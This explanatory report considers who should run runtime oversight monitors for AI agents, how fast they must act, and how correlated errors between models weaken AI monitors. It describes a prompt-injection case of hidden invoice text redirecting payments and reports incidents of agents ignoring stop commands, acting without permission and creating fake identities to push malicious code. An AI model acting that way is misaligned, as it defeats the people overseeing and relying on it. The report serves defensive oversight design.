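# Where to place an oversight monitor for AI: with a regulator, with an independent body, or inside the system by law

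## What an oversight monitor does and the three places it can sit

An oversight monitor is the people, software, or both that watch an AI system while it runs and can step in when it goes wrong. They can hold or reverse a single action, or stop the system altogether. A bank employee who has to approve an AI system's larger payments is a monitor, as is a program that screens a chatbot's answers and withholds the dangerous ones. Other safeguards include engineers' reviews of a design before release and auditors' checks of the records afterwards. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026), a philosophical paper, also treats human oversight as something that happens while a system is in use and acting in the world.

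Much of the recent argument about monitors concerns AI agents. An agent is a large language model, the kind of software behind chatbots, with tools that let it do things such as send an email, edit a file or transfer money. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes goal autonomy, which stays with the human user, from solution autonomy, which the agent has. The user says what to achieve and the agent works out how, so its actions can surprise the people who answer for them. Usually one company, the developer, makes the model, and another, the operator, puts it to work. The operator might be a bank or a power grid company. Either company could run the monitor, as could a government regulator or an outside organisation with no stake in the system. The choice affects how much the monitor's staff can see and whom they answer to.

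### Four steps in a bank that pays its bills by agent

Suppose a bank has an AI agent pay its suppliers. The agent reads each emailed invoice, matches it to an order and instructs the bank's payment system to pay. One day an invoice contains hidden text telling the agent to send the money to a different account. Security researchers call this a prompt injection. It works because a language model takes in instructions and data through the same channel. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, describe a real case in which text on a webpage directed Perplexity's Comet agent to a user's banking site to extract login details.

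The bank's monitor first has to observe. It needs the proposed payment, with the amount, payee and account number, and preferably the invoice and a log of what the agent did beforehand. Srikumar and Nguyen argue that for a bank whose agents sign up new clients, recording every model call, reasoning step and tool use would cost too much to be practical. Other companies would also hold some of the data, and they do not share it.

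Next the monitor has to judge the agent's behaviour. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes this step as comparing behaviour with a benchmark, which may be a performance threshold, a legal standard or a professional norm. A simple rule catches the forged invoice, because the account number differs from the one on file. Professional norms are much harder to put into a rule. When an agent turns away a new client, someone who knows the field has to decide whether the refusal was defensible or discriminatory.

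The monitor then intervenes by holding the payment and escalating the question, which means passing it to an employee who can telephone the supplier. Gaube and colleagues say the overseer must understand enough to recognise that action is needed and have enough control to carry it out. The overseer must also act in time, because a bank may never recover money that has left. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) lists financial transactions among the irreversible actions for which review after the fact may not be enough, and recommends confirmation before high-impact steps and an undo function where feasible. It also describes control software that traces which later steps depend on a held action and suspends only those, so the agent would go on paying the other invoices. The monitor's time budget is the interval between the first wrong action and harm that is unacceptable or beyond repair.

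Last, the monitor reports what it found. The bank's security team learns that someone may have broken into a supplier's mailbox, the developer learns of an attack that worked on its model, and a regulator can warn other banks. In October 2026, three US agencies published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents with "rogue" agents. The practices cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*). The operator does most of the preparation and recovery, regardless of who runs the monitor.

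### Running a monitor, checking one and setting its limits

People use "oversight" for three jobs. Running a monitor means carrying out the four steps on live actions to decide, in the bank's case, whether a payment goes out. Checking means testing whether someone else's monitor works, for instance by feeding it forged invoices and counting how many it stops. Setting limits means deciding what the monitor enforces, such as the amount above which a person must approve a payment.

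In October 2026, large US banks decided within a single week that outside AI agents may see customers' accounts but may not move money on their own, according to the trade publication PYMNTS in *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026). A month earlier, the payments company Ant International had introduced a business account through which agents can move money within set permissions, which PYMNTS describes in *AI Agents Are Getting Their Own Bank Accounts* (2026). Either kind of limit reduces what can go wrong, but whoever sets it has to foresee the failure. Srikumar and Nguyen therefore answer people who would rather constrain agents than monitor them by arguing that monitoring exists for the failures nobody predicted.

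In a hospital, different people can do the jobs. Gaube and colleagues give the example of a radiologist who corrects an error in an AI-generated report on one patient, a system designer who tracks the tool's accuracy over many patients and retrains it, and a compliance officer who uses patient reports to order retraining. All three monitor and intervene, and Gaube and colleagues count them all as oversight, but only the radiologist can keep the wrong report from affecting that patient.

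Many proposals described as independent or regulatory oversight concern checking or limits, and leave the operator to run the monitor. Reed and colleagues find that regulators' oversight today is mainly retrospective and relies on information the firm supplies. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, but on their reading the organisation using the system must monitor it, keep logs and suspend it if risks emerge. Technical standards are similar. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) cites AIUC-1, a certification standard for agents that includes a control to prevent unauthorised agent actions. The standard sets that objective but deliberately doesn't specify how to block such an action when an agent attempts it. Embedded assessments, in which outside evaluators work inside an AI developer with access close to that of its staff,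 are also mostly checking.

Checking and limits still matter, because a monitor that nobody tests may have stopped working months ago. But a board that hears its agents are "under independent oversight" also needs to know who can stop a payment before it leaves. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) proposes that an organisation claiming human oversight should be able to identify a point in the action where someone can intervene before the consequence follows. If there is no such point, the oversight probably exists on the organisation chart but has no effect on the system.

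### The three placements

A built-in monitor is part of the operator's own system, or of infrastructure that the system's actions must pass through, such as a payment network. The operator may install it by choice or because the law requires it. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes an existing example, OpenShell, an open-source program from the chip maker NVIDIA. OpenShell runs an agent inside a sandbox, a closed environment that restricts what the agent can reach, and the sandbox freezes the agent if the supervisor monitoring it disconnects.

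When the monitor sits with a regulator, a public authority runs it under powers granted by a legislature. The authority could take a live feed from the firms it supervises or watch something they all use. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) reports a British trial of the second approach. Stein, who works at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tracked the public repositories where programmers publish tools for agents. The work on tools that move money was part of a trial monitoring project with the UK's financial authorities. The project only observed and reported. Its method can detect that people are downloading a payment tool, but it cannot tell whether any agent then uses the tool, and it cannot hold a payment.

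An independent body is an organisation separate from the developer, the operator and any government regulator. The electricity industry has had one for years. Monitoring Analytics, a private firm, watches for abuse of market power in the wholesale power markets that PJM runs in part of the eastern United States. According to PJM's *Independent Market Monitor*, the firm monitors, investigates, evaluates and reports separately from PJM's staff and members. *FERC Denies PJM's Effort to Limit Authority of its Independent Market Monitor* (2019), a note by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, explains that the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) upheld the monitor's general right to file complaints against PJM. A complaint is slower than a hold on a transaction, though, and depends on a regulator to act on it.

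### Independence and capacity

Software engineers have had to define independence because spacecraft and other critical systems need someone other than the programmers to test the code. The US National Academies described it in 1993 as the freedom to work without interference or restraint, and called it the most misunderstood feature of such testing. NASA's *IV&V Services Overview* takes three criteria for independence from the engineering body IEEE. Technical independence means the testers use their own expertise to assess the product. Managerial independence means a separate organisation chooses what to examine, how and when. Financial independence means a separate organisation holds the budget.

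An AI monitor can be independent of the system's operator, of government, or of both. Independence from the operator covers most of the managerial and financial criteria. The operator should not be able to cut the monitor's budget, choose its cases or dismiss its staff after an unwelcome alarm. Independence from government matters when the state operates the system or has its own reasons for keeping it running. A regulator may be largely independent of the operator but have little independence from government.

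Technical independence needs a wider meaning for AI than it has at NASA, because a monitor may itself be an AI model. If the bank's monitor runs on the same language model as its payment agent, one line of hidden text might fool both. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when a single fault disables both a system and its safeguard. One reason to expect such failures, according to Stein, is that many agents share an underlying model, and a fault in that model spreads to everything built on it. An outside organisation with its own budget can still lack technical independence if it rents the same model as the bank.

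Independence also comes in degrees. In a settlement PJM offered in 2007, recorded in an order from FERC (2008), an outside monitor independent of PJM's management would report to PJM's board under a contract the board administered. This arrangement may meet the managerial criterion, but it looks weaker on the financial one because the contract is with the board of the organisation being monitored. NASA is not fully strict either, since a separate directorate funds its testing programme but individual projects may pay for services directly.

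Capacity is everything a monitor needs to use its independence: data, skill, staff, computing and legal power. Reed and colleagues make a similar list for human reviewers, who need visibility, expertise, authority and the practical means to act. They doubt that regulators can hire enough experts, and think the expertise may exist only among staff at the major AI providers, who might therefore have to analyse system-wide risks themselves. Microsoft funds the project behind their paper, which is a possible conflict of interest. The cost of computing depends on the monitor's design. Srikumar and Nguyen report that Anthropic's classifiers, programs that screen a model's output in real time, once added 23% to the computing bill and now add about 1%, because a light check covers all the traffic and the expensive analysis runs only on what it flags. Legal power is easy to overlook. Gaube and colleagues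 warn of arrangements that make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so.

### Closeness and distance

A monitor closer to the system gets more information and can act faster, but it is less independent. Inside a bank's payment system, a monitor receives each payment before it leaves, along with the invoice and the supplier's history. But it belongs to the bank, which has to deal with the delayed payments and annoyed suppliers that false alarms cause. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that effective oversight can be expensive enough to undermine the main reason for using an agent, which is that it can work alone. Reed and colleagues add a legal motive for monitoring less. A firm that monitors little can plausibly plead ignorance when something goes wrong, whereas one that monitors thoroughly creates evidence against itself and a duty to act on it.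 This motive is stronger for some harms than for others. A bank that loses its own money to a forged invoice wants a good monitor, but it has less reason to look when the loss falls on customers who may never trace it back to the bank.

A regulator or an independent body avoids most of these pressures, but it receives information later and with less context, often in a form the operator chose. Moving the monitor closer to the system does not fully solve this, because no single position provides all the relevant information. Reed and colleagues describe a supply chain in which developers know their models' weaknesses but not how customers will use the models, while users know their own business but little about those weaknesses.

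A distant monitor does have one advantage in information, since it can observe many firms at once. Sheldon Mills, who led a review for Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), expects some harms to arise between firms, for example when many of them rely on the same model and it changes. In *The Mills Review*, Mills (2026) recommends that the FCA build AI-enabled supervision to find patterns that no individual firm can see. The FCA will decide whether to do this. Even if it does, the proposal is for detecting risks across the market, and somebody else would still have to stop the bank's forged payment.

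### Why the question has become pressing

Until recently, a person could review what most AI systems did before it took effect, and many firms still work this way. Mills found that retail financial firms mostly keep humans in the loop, but that AI able to take actions, largely absent in earlier years, is now in pilots and live use. In June 2026 Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, addressed this change in *Agents of change*, a speech to central bankers (Breeden, 2026). Seers (2026), reporting for Reuters, quotes Breeden as saying that a human in the loop for every agent action is unlikely to be realistic, and that the Bank's rules were not written with autonomous agents in mind.

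The best figures on scale come from Stein, who examined 177,436 publicly available agent tools. Between November 2024 and February 2026, the share of use, estimated from downloads, going to tools that change something (action tools) rather than read or analyse it rose from 27% to 65%. Software development accounts for 90% of the downloads, and most of the action tools serve medium-stakes work such as editing files. The figures are therefore better evidence that agents now act than that they act in critical settings. Stein identifies financial transactions as an exception, a potentially high-stakes area that is growing fast.

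For critical functions, the evidence consists of official statements rather than counts. In the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026), cybersecurity agencies from five countries state that agents increasingly operate across critical infrastructure and defence, but advise organisations to use them only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Some organisations therefore seem to be using agents for riskier work than the agencies advise. Srikumar and Nguyen say no mature system exists for monitoring the volume of agents that companies now deploy. In March 2026 an internal agent at Meta exposed sensitive user and company data, and nobody caught it for two hours.

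## Working out how quickly the monitor must act

Whether two hours is too slow depends on what can go wrong in that time. An agent that puts documents in the wrong folders could run for a week before its mistakes did much harm, while a faulty trading program can bankrupt its owner in a morning. An operator should therefore work out how quickly the monitor must act before choosing who runs it, because the answer often rules out some options.

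### The calculation

The first step is to list the harmful actions the system could take, including those outside its job that its access would allow. A bank's payment agent might pay the wrong account, pay an invoice twice, overwrite a supplier's stored details or email a confidential contract to a stranger. In *SEC Charges Knight Capital With Violations of Market Access Rule* (SEC, 2013), Daniel Hawke, a US financial enforcement official, similarly advised stockbrokers to look at every component of every system and ask what would happen if it malfunctioned. Some agents need much less of this work than others. Srikumar and Nguyen contrast an agent that summarises meeting notes with one that runs compliance checks on loan applications.

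Each harmful action then needs a time budget. Where losses build up gradually, someone senior has to decide how large a loss is unacceptable, and the budget is that amount divided by the rate of loss. Where the harm comes all at once, as with a leaked file, the budget is the delay between the action and its effect, which may be zero. A system will usually have several budgets, and a monitor may be fast enough to meet only some of them.

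The last step is to compare each budget with the time the monitor takes:

**detection time + decision time + intervention time ≤ time budget**

Detection time runs from the first wrong action until an alarm reaches a person or program able to respond, so an alarm in an unread inbox doesn't end it. Decision time runs from then until a person or program decides to step in, including any escalation to a manager. Intervention time runs from that decision until the wrong actions stop, including any already in a queue.

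A monitor's response time includes detection, decision and intervention, and it is easy to measure only part of it. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced that agents it was testing had carried out sustained, potentially harmful activity against real people and organisations. One had created fake online identities to press someone into approving malicious code. *Meta says its AI model hacked another company* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the institute contained the incident within roughly an hour of discovering it. That hour covers decision and intervention but leaves out detection, the time the agents had been active before anyone noticed. Operators should also plan for slow cases, such as an alarm at three in the morning on a public holiday, because an average response time hides them.

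### An illustrative bank

An imaginary bank has agents that perform 1,000,000 actions a day, or about 12 a second. When the agents are faulty, the bank loses £50,000 a minute.

| Time until the fault stops | Actions taken | Loss | Who might stop it that quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | about 12 | about £833 | An automatic check in the payment system |
| 15 minutes | about 10,400 | £750,000 | An employee on shift who sees the alarm promptly |
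| 1 day | 1,000,000 | £72 million | Someone who reads the next day's report |

These calculations assume that the bank loses a constant £50,000 a minute. Real losses are rarely so steady. They might level off once an account is empty, or speed up if other agents rely on records that the faulty ones have corrupted. A fault could also cause no loss until the monthly payroll, then cause all of it within a minute. A bank should use its own estimate of losses in the worst period.

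If the board will not accept a loss above £1 million, the time budget is 20 minutes. A monitor that needs five minutes to detect the fault, ten to get a decision from the duty manager and two to shut the agents down meets this budget with three minutes to spare. If the board lowers its limit to £100,000, the budget falls to two minutes and the shutdown alone uses all of it. The bank can then make the monitor faster or lengthen the budget, for instance by capping the value of payments per minute, since halving the rate of loss doubles the time available.

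A regulator that receives daily reports could not stop the fault at this bank in time, however expert its staff. *Regulating AI Agents* argues more generally that intermittent oversight does not equip public authorities to intervene in what agents do. A regulator could still decide how high the cap on payments should be.

### Actions that nobody can undo

The harm from an irreversible action is complete once the action takes effect, so a monitor that starts work afterwards has no time to prevent it. The monitor therefore has to check the action before it is taken, and the system has to wait for the result. This applies whether the monitor is a person or a program. Even a program that can examine a payment in a tenth of a second is fast enough only if the payment is held until the check finishes.

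Some actions are irreversible only because of the system's design. A mail program that erases deleted messages immediately could instead keep them for 30 days, giving their owner time to notice a mistake. Adding delays and undo functions like this lets an operator reserve advance checks for the actions that need them.

A monitor also needs a way to stop the agent that doesn't depend on the agent's cooperation. In February 2026 Summer Yue, head of safety at Meta's AI division, described an agent called OpenClaw that deleted emails despite clear instructions not to. Yue noticed the fault and told the agent to stop, but it ignored the commands, according to The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta*. Cutting off the agent's access to the mailbox would have been more dependable than sending it another instruction.

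### Knight Capital: 45 minutes in 2012

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012 its order router, a program that splits customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges, began sending unwanted orders. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) found that a technician had failed to copy new code to one of eight servers (*In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, 2013). The old code on that server included a disused function that no longer stopped when it had filled an order.

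An internal system at Knight sent staff the first warning at 8:01 a.m., an hour and a half before the market opened, and by 9:30 it had sent 97 emails identifying the router and the error. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. After the market opened, the router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. Knight was left with unwanted positions of roughly $6.65 billion and lost more than $460 million.

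Dividing the loss by 45 minutes gives about $10.2 million a minute, or $170,000 a second. This is only an average. The loss came from positions that Knight still had to exit, and those positions may not have grown evenly. At that average rate, if Knight could have tolerated a $10 million loss, its time budget would have been about one minute.

The SEC found that senior staff at Knight saw a large position building up in one account when the market opened, so detection after the opening took little of the 45 minutes. Their tool for judging the position was poor. It showed trades only after they had happened, raised no automatic alerts, did not display the limits that applied and ran late when trading was heavy. But the larger failure was that Knight had no guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system, so its technology staff looked for the cause while the router went on trading.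 One attempted repair removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which set off the old function on those servers too. A standing rule to disconnect the system before looking for the cause would have helped more than a faster alarm.

An automatic stop would have been quicker still. The account involved had a position limit of $2 million, but Knight had not connected the limit to the router. The unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so a connected limit would have taken effect in roughly one second. The account also held positions from other sources, so such a limit might have interrupted some legitimate trading. The SEC suggested another control, comparing the orders leaving the router with those entering it, and found that Knight broke the US market access rule by not having adequate checks at that point. Knight already had automatic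 shutdowns for certain strategies in one of its trading groups.

### The flash crash: half a second in 2010

On 6 May 2010 US share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. The staffs of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, investigated together. They released their findings that September, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) carried an edited summary.

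At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a mutual fund group started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at about 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price, so it sold faster as volume rose. It finished in 20 minutes. The same group had once taken more than five hours to sell as many contracts, using manual trading and programs that took account of price.

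The E-mini fell about 3% in the four minutes from 2:41 and another 1.7% in the 15 seconds before 2:45:28. Terrence Duffy, executive chairman of CME Group, which owns the exchange where the E-mini trades, told a Senate subcommittee that a drop of 12.75 points had taken about 500 milliseconds. No person could have detected that fall, decided what to do and acted before it was over.

The exchange's software stopped trading for five seconds. Duffy (2010) explained in *Testimony of Terrence A. Duffy* that the exchange had set the pause's length and trigger in advance. The trigger was a move of 6 points, or about 0.5 per cent of the index. During the pause, traders could submit, change or cancel orders, but the exchange completed no trades. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues report in *The Flash Crash* that trading restarted with the same kind of auction that opens each day. The price then rose by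 more than 40 points in three minutes.

A recovery that follows a pause does not prove that the pause caused it, and Duffy had an interest in crediting the exchange's own software. The comparison with individual shares is more persuasive. Duffy testified that the stock market had no equivalent function and that some shares kept falling for minutes. Accenture traded at one cent at 2:47:54, more than two minutes after the futures turned. The New York Stock Exchange had slowed trading in Accenture by then, but Duffy believed that orders went to other exchanges without comparable protection. If that is right, a monitor on only one of several routes may just divert harmful actions to the others. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that an advisory committee later judged that the five-second pause had worked well that day but might be too short if major news were moving the market.

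Pausing trading also did some harm. Many trading firms had automatic pauses that gave staff time to assess the situation before trading again, and a significant number then stayed out of the market. With so few firms left trading, some shares changed hands for a penny and others for $100,000. That evening the exchanges and the brokers' self-regulatory body agreed to cancel more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40. This reversed the worst errors, but a seller who had received half the earlier price had to accept the loss.

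### The Meta agent that gave bad advice

The data exposure at Meta in March 2026 lasted nearly two hours and involved no fast trading. An engineer had asked an internal agent to analyse a colleague's technical question. The agent posted an answer on the company's forum without being told to, and the colleague followed the advice. Engineers could then access sensitive company and user data without permission. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating. Engadget's *A Meta agentic AI sparked a security incident by acting without permission*, which draws on reporting by The Information, adds that Meta's internal report found other, unspecified causes. According to Futurism's *Panic Stations*, a spokesperson stressed that the agent had made no technical changes.

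A monitor that examined only an agent's changes to computer systems would probably have let the forum post through. The list of harmful actions therefore has to include advice that employees are likely to follow. A check on changes to access permissions, by a person or an agent, might also have caught the problem before any data was exposed.

It is hard to estimate how quickly the monitor must act here, because the harm becomes irreversible when someone copies the data, which could happen in the first minute or never. Meta said nobody had mishandled user data, and The Decoder reports no evidence that anyone exploited the access. Engadget said this might be luck. An operator should not treat two hours as safe just because nothing worse happened this time.

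### How much time each mode of human involvement leaves

Engineers often describe a person's role by their position relative to the "loop", the cycle in which a system takes in information, decides and acts. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) proposes four modes for critical infrastructure such as electricity and water. The first three columns below summarise the paper's scheme, and the last applies the time budget to it.

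| Mode | The person's role | Suggested use | Time for a person to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human out of the loop | None in routine operation; the system has preset safety limits and fallbacks | Balancing a power grid within milliseconds | None while it runs |
| Human on the loop | Supervises and can interrupt or take over | Predictive maintenance and steady operation | Enough only if the budget is longer than the person's full response |
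| Human in the loop | Must approve the action before it happens | Restoring or reconfiguring a service | Enough, if waiting is safe |
| Human in command | Sets goals, safety limits and rules for escalation | Crises and disaster recovery | Enough for decisions made before or after the fast events |

Sharma and Pursiainen regard the difference between a supervisor "on the loop" and one "in the loop" as crucial. A supervisor on the loop has to act faster than the system. When the supervisor is in the loop, the system waits for approval, so this mode suits irreversible actions. But if a grid needs an adjustment within milliseconds to prevent a blackout, waiting for approval would cause the blackout.

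Supervision on the loop is the easiest of the four to overestimate because it appears to give humans control. It works when a pump is slowly wearing out, but at Knight, senior employees watched the positions grow and still failed to stop the router for 45 minutes. Sharma and Pursiainen also warn that a continuous stream of alerts can overload operators and delay their responses, and that stress worsens human judgement in a crisis. A realistic decision time has to allow for these effects.

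They expect an operator to use more than one mode within a system. The bank in the example might let software block payments that break a rule, require a person's approval for new payees, and have a supervisor watch for slower problems such as rising complaints.

### Whether speed rules out human oversight

When a system acts in milliseconds, people cannot approve every action or notice a fault in time to stop it by hand, but they can do other parts of the oversight work at their own pace.

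People can set limits in advance. Staff at the Chicago exchange did not have to react within half a second on 6 May 2010, because the exchange had already chosen what size of price move would stop trading and for how long. Limits work only when software enforces them, as Knight's unconnected $2 million limit shows, and only when the failure is large enough to reach them. The market-wide circuit breakers did not take effect that day because, according to Duffy, the main index fell just short of 10% at a time of day when the trigger was 20%.

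People can also approve rare actions. If one in ten thousand of the illustrative bank's actions is both irreversible and large, its staff have 100 a day to consider, and the agents can carry out the rest without approval. This depends on software recognising those actions. A forged invoice for a modest sum would not reach a person if size were the only criterion.

The decision to restart usually allows the most time, provided the system can safely stay off. In the flash crash, many trading firms had software stop trading and people decide whether to resume. The drawback was that some firms went back to manual trading and could follow only some of their shares while volume rose nearly tenfold. Whoever authorises a restart also needs evidence that the fault has gone. If Knight had disconnected its router promptly but then made the same mistaken repair and switched everything back on, all eight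 servers could have sent bad orders. Restarting one server, with a low limit on what it could trade, would have exposed the mistake with much smaller losses.

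## Designing a monitor inside the system

If a monitor has only a few seconds to step in, it must be software built into the system or into infrastructure the system's actions pass through. Such software may still not work. Knight Capital had a suitable position limit, but nobody had connected it to the order router. The designer of a built-in monitor has to decide where it intercepts actions, what information it receives, how it evaluates those actions, what happens to the system when it steps in, and who may overrule it.

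### Where the monitor intercepts actions

An agent's action passes through several companies' computers before it has any effect. When the imaginary bank's agent pays an invoice, the language model, which usually runs on the developer's servers, writes a short request for the payment. The bank's software turns this request into an instruction to its payment system, and a payment network carries the instruction to the supplier's bank. A monitor could hold the payment at any of these points.

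| Interception point | Information available there | What a monitor there can stop | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's servers | Text entering and leaving the model, for many customers | One answer, or a customer's whole account | The operator's own records |
| Operator's gateway | The proposed action, the operator's records, the agent's earlier steps | One action | Activity at other firms |
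| Exchange or payment network | Transactions from every member | One transaction, or all trading | The agent's reasons for acting |
| Cloud host | Use of computers and network connections | The whole system | The meaning of individual actions |

A gateway is a program that every request from the agent to a tool must pass through. In a sound design, the gateway holds the password to the payment system and the agent does not, so a request that the gateway blocks goes no further. The gateway can also look up the bank's records, such as the account number on file for each supplier. The developer has no copy of those records, but its staff might notice the same hidden text in invoices at forty companies before any of those companies does. If the operator runs the model on its own machines, requests don't pass through the developer's servers, and the developer's staff can't spot such patterns.

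If a monitor is built into shared infrastructure, a careless operator cannot leave it out. The Chicago exchange's pause in 2010 applied to every firm trading the E-mini, including any that had no safeguards of their own. A payment network could similarly hold transfers when a dozen banks start paying the same new account within an hour. But the network has to apply the same rules to thousands of businesses and has little information about each payment beyond the amount and the payee, so there would be no obvious reason to stop a single modest payment to a fraudster.

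The gateway is probably the best place for the main monitor for most operators, because it is the last point where both the action and the reasons for it are available. Monitors elsewhere can serve as backups.

### What information reaches the monitor

Reactor engineers count the measuring instruments as part of the safety equipment. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the country's reactors, cites a standard in its proposed rule *Incorporation by Reference of Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers Standard 603-2018* (2025) under which a reactor's protection system includes everything from the sensors to the input terminals of the devices that act. A bank can follow the same principle. Its monitor should read the account number from the payment instruction, not from the agent's summary, and compare it with a supplier file that the agent has no permission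 to edit.

More information does not always make a monitor safer. A monitor that reads the whole invoice can judge whether the goods make sense for the bank, but if it is a language model, it also reads the hidden text. A rule that receives only two account numbers is unaffected by hidden text, but it cannot detect when a genuine supplier bills for goods that never arrived. The bank may want both kinds of check, each receiving only the information it needs.

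Many agents write out their reasoning before they act, and a monitor can read it. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that this reasoning is becoming a weaker source of evidence. A monitor that uses it should therefore also be able to work from the agent's actions alone.

### Fixed rules or an AI model as judge

A fixed rule compares a fact with a limit, such as a payment with the daily maximum. Rules are quick, and engineers can test them thoroughly. A draft guide from the NRC, *Guidance for the Power, Instrumentation, and Control Portions of Safety Systems* (2025), explains that the behaviour of reactor safety systems must be "predictable and repeatable", so that the same inputs always produce the same outputs, at a time engineers can define in advance. A simple rule can meet this standard, but getting a language model to meet it is much harder because a small change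 in wording may change the model's answer.

The simplest rules concern permissions. *AI Agents Under EU Law* describes "privilege minimization outside the generative model" as a security challenge particular to agents. This means restricting the agent's access with ordinary software instead of instructing the model to behave. The paper lists a typical finance agent's tasks, from reading invoices to triggering payment. None of them requires permission to add a supplier, so the bank should not grant it.

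Because rules cannot assess meaning, a list of forbidden words will not reliably identify an email that reveals the terms of a confidential contract, but a language model often can. Many operators will therefore need both rules and an AI judge, and should decide in advance which prevails when they disagree. A cautious arrangement lets the AI judge hold actions that the rules allow, but never release actions that the rules block. Errors by the AI judge can then delay legitimate actions or miss harmful ones that the rules allow, but they cannot weaken the rules.

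### How often the system and its monitor fail together

Suppose the bank's agent accepts one forged invoice in a hundred, and the monitor misses one in a hundred. If the failures are independent, one forged invoice in 10,000 gets past both and leads to a payment.

However, the failures may have a common cause. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) links common-cause failures in older analogue equipment to slow processes such as corrosion. In software, every copy may have the same fault from the first day.

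A standard way to allow for this is to assume that a share β of each component's failures is common to both. The probability that both fail is then:

**βp + ((1 − β)p)²**

The first term covers the shared failures, which disable both components at once. The second covers the remaining failures, which coincide only by chance. With β = 0.1, the first term is 0.001 and the second is 0.000081, for a total of about 0.0011, or eleven times the figure for independent failures.

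| Share of failures in common (β) | Probability that both fail | Payments per 10,000 forged invoices |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001 | 1 |
| 0.01 | about 0.0002 | 2 |
| 0.1 | about 0.0011 | 11 |
| 0.5 | about 0.0050 | 50 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 100 |

If the agent and monitor share even 1% of their failures, the risk doubles. At 10%, shared failures make up more than nine-tenths of the total risk, so the bank would gain little by improving how the monitor handles other failures. It would do better to look for what the agent and monitor have in common, such as a language model, supplier file or login server.

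### Whether different AI models make different mistakes

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 suggest that buying the agent and the monitor from different companies reduces β less than one might expect.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards, one with 349 models and the other with 71. They measured how often each pair of models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On the smaller leaderboard this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if the models had picked wrong answers at random. On the larger one it happened 42% of the time, compared with about 13%. Agreement was higher between models from the same company, and also between accurate models from different companies. One pair with no publicly stated connection gave the same wrong answer almost every time both were wrong.

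Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found a similar trend with a measure that adjusts for accuracy, since two accurate models often agree just by being right. They sorted 130 models into five groups by ability and compared models from different developers within each group. They found that more capable models made more similar mistakes.

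In one study, nine models marked free-text answers from 39 models without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between mark and similarity. Part of this reflects ability, because capable models resemble each other and deserve good marks. With accuracy held constant, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. A monitor with this bias would be most lenient towards agents that resemble it.

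The closest match to the bank's problem comes from Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*. They had pairs of models judge the same true and false claims, using 15 models from five families and five sets of claims. They were interested in "false agreement", where both models accept a false claim and so neither raises an objection. Its probability is:

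**p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))**

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two models' error rates on false claims, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If both error rates are 0.01 and ρ is 0.1, the result is about 0.0011, nearly the same as the common-cause formula gives for β = 0.1. When error rates are low and equal, the correlation is therefore a rough estimate of β.

Gorbett and colleagues used probes, small programs that read a model's internal activity instead of its answers. They measured an average correlation of 0.36 within model families and 0.26 across them. Changing families reduced false agreement only from 9.8% to 8.9% of false claims with one type of probe, and increased it from 8.4% to 8.9% with another. They conclude that an overseer's family matters less than its accuracy.

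This conclusion depends partly on how often the models were wrong. Errors were common in these tests, so many would have coincided by chance even if they were uncorrelated. If each model erred only once in a hundred and the same correlations held, two models from the same family would both accept 37 false claims in 10,000, and two from different families would both accept 27. Using a different family would then remove about a quarter of the joint failures, a useful reduction, but they would still be 27 times as common as if the models erred independently. Nobody has shown that the correlations hold at such low error rates.

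Probes, which read a model's internal activity, did not make errors more independent either. At comparable settings, they reduced false agreement from 13.3% to 9.1%, but Gorbett and colleagues attribute the whole reduction to greater accuracy. Only developers, and operators that run the model themselves, can use probes.

Adding more models runs into the same difficulty. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, taking the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. A panel of k judges with an average error correlation of φ is equivalent to k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)φ) independent judges, so these nine, with a correlation of 0.391, were equivalent to about 2.2. Adding more judges with the same correlation would not raise that figure above 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions, while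 independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time.

The best single model can do better than a vote. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best model alone was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 had the correct answer on 98.4% of questions, but the vote often failed to select it.

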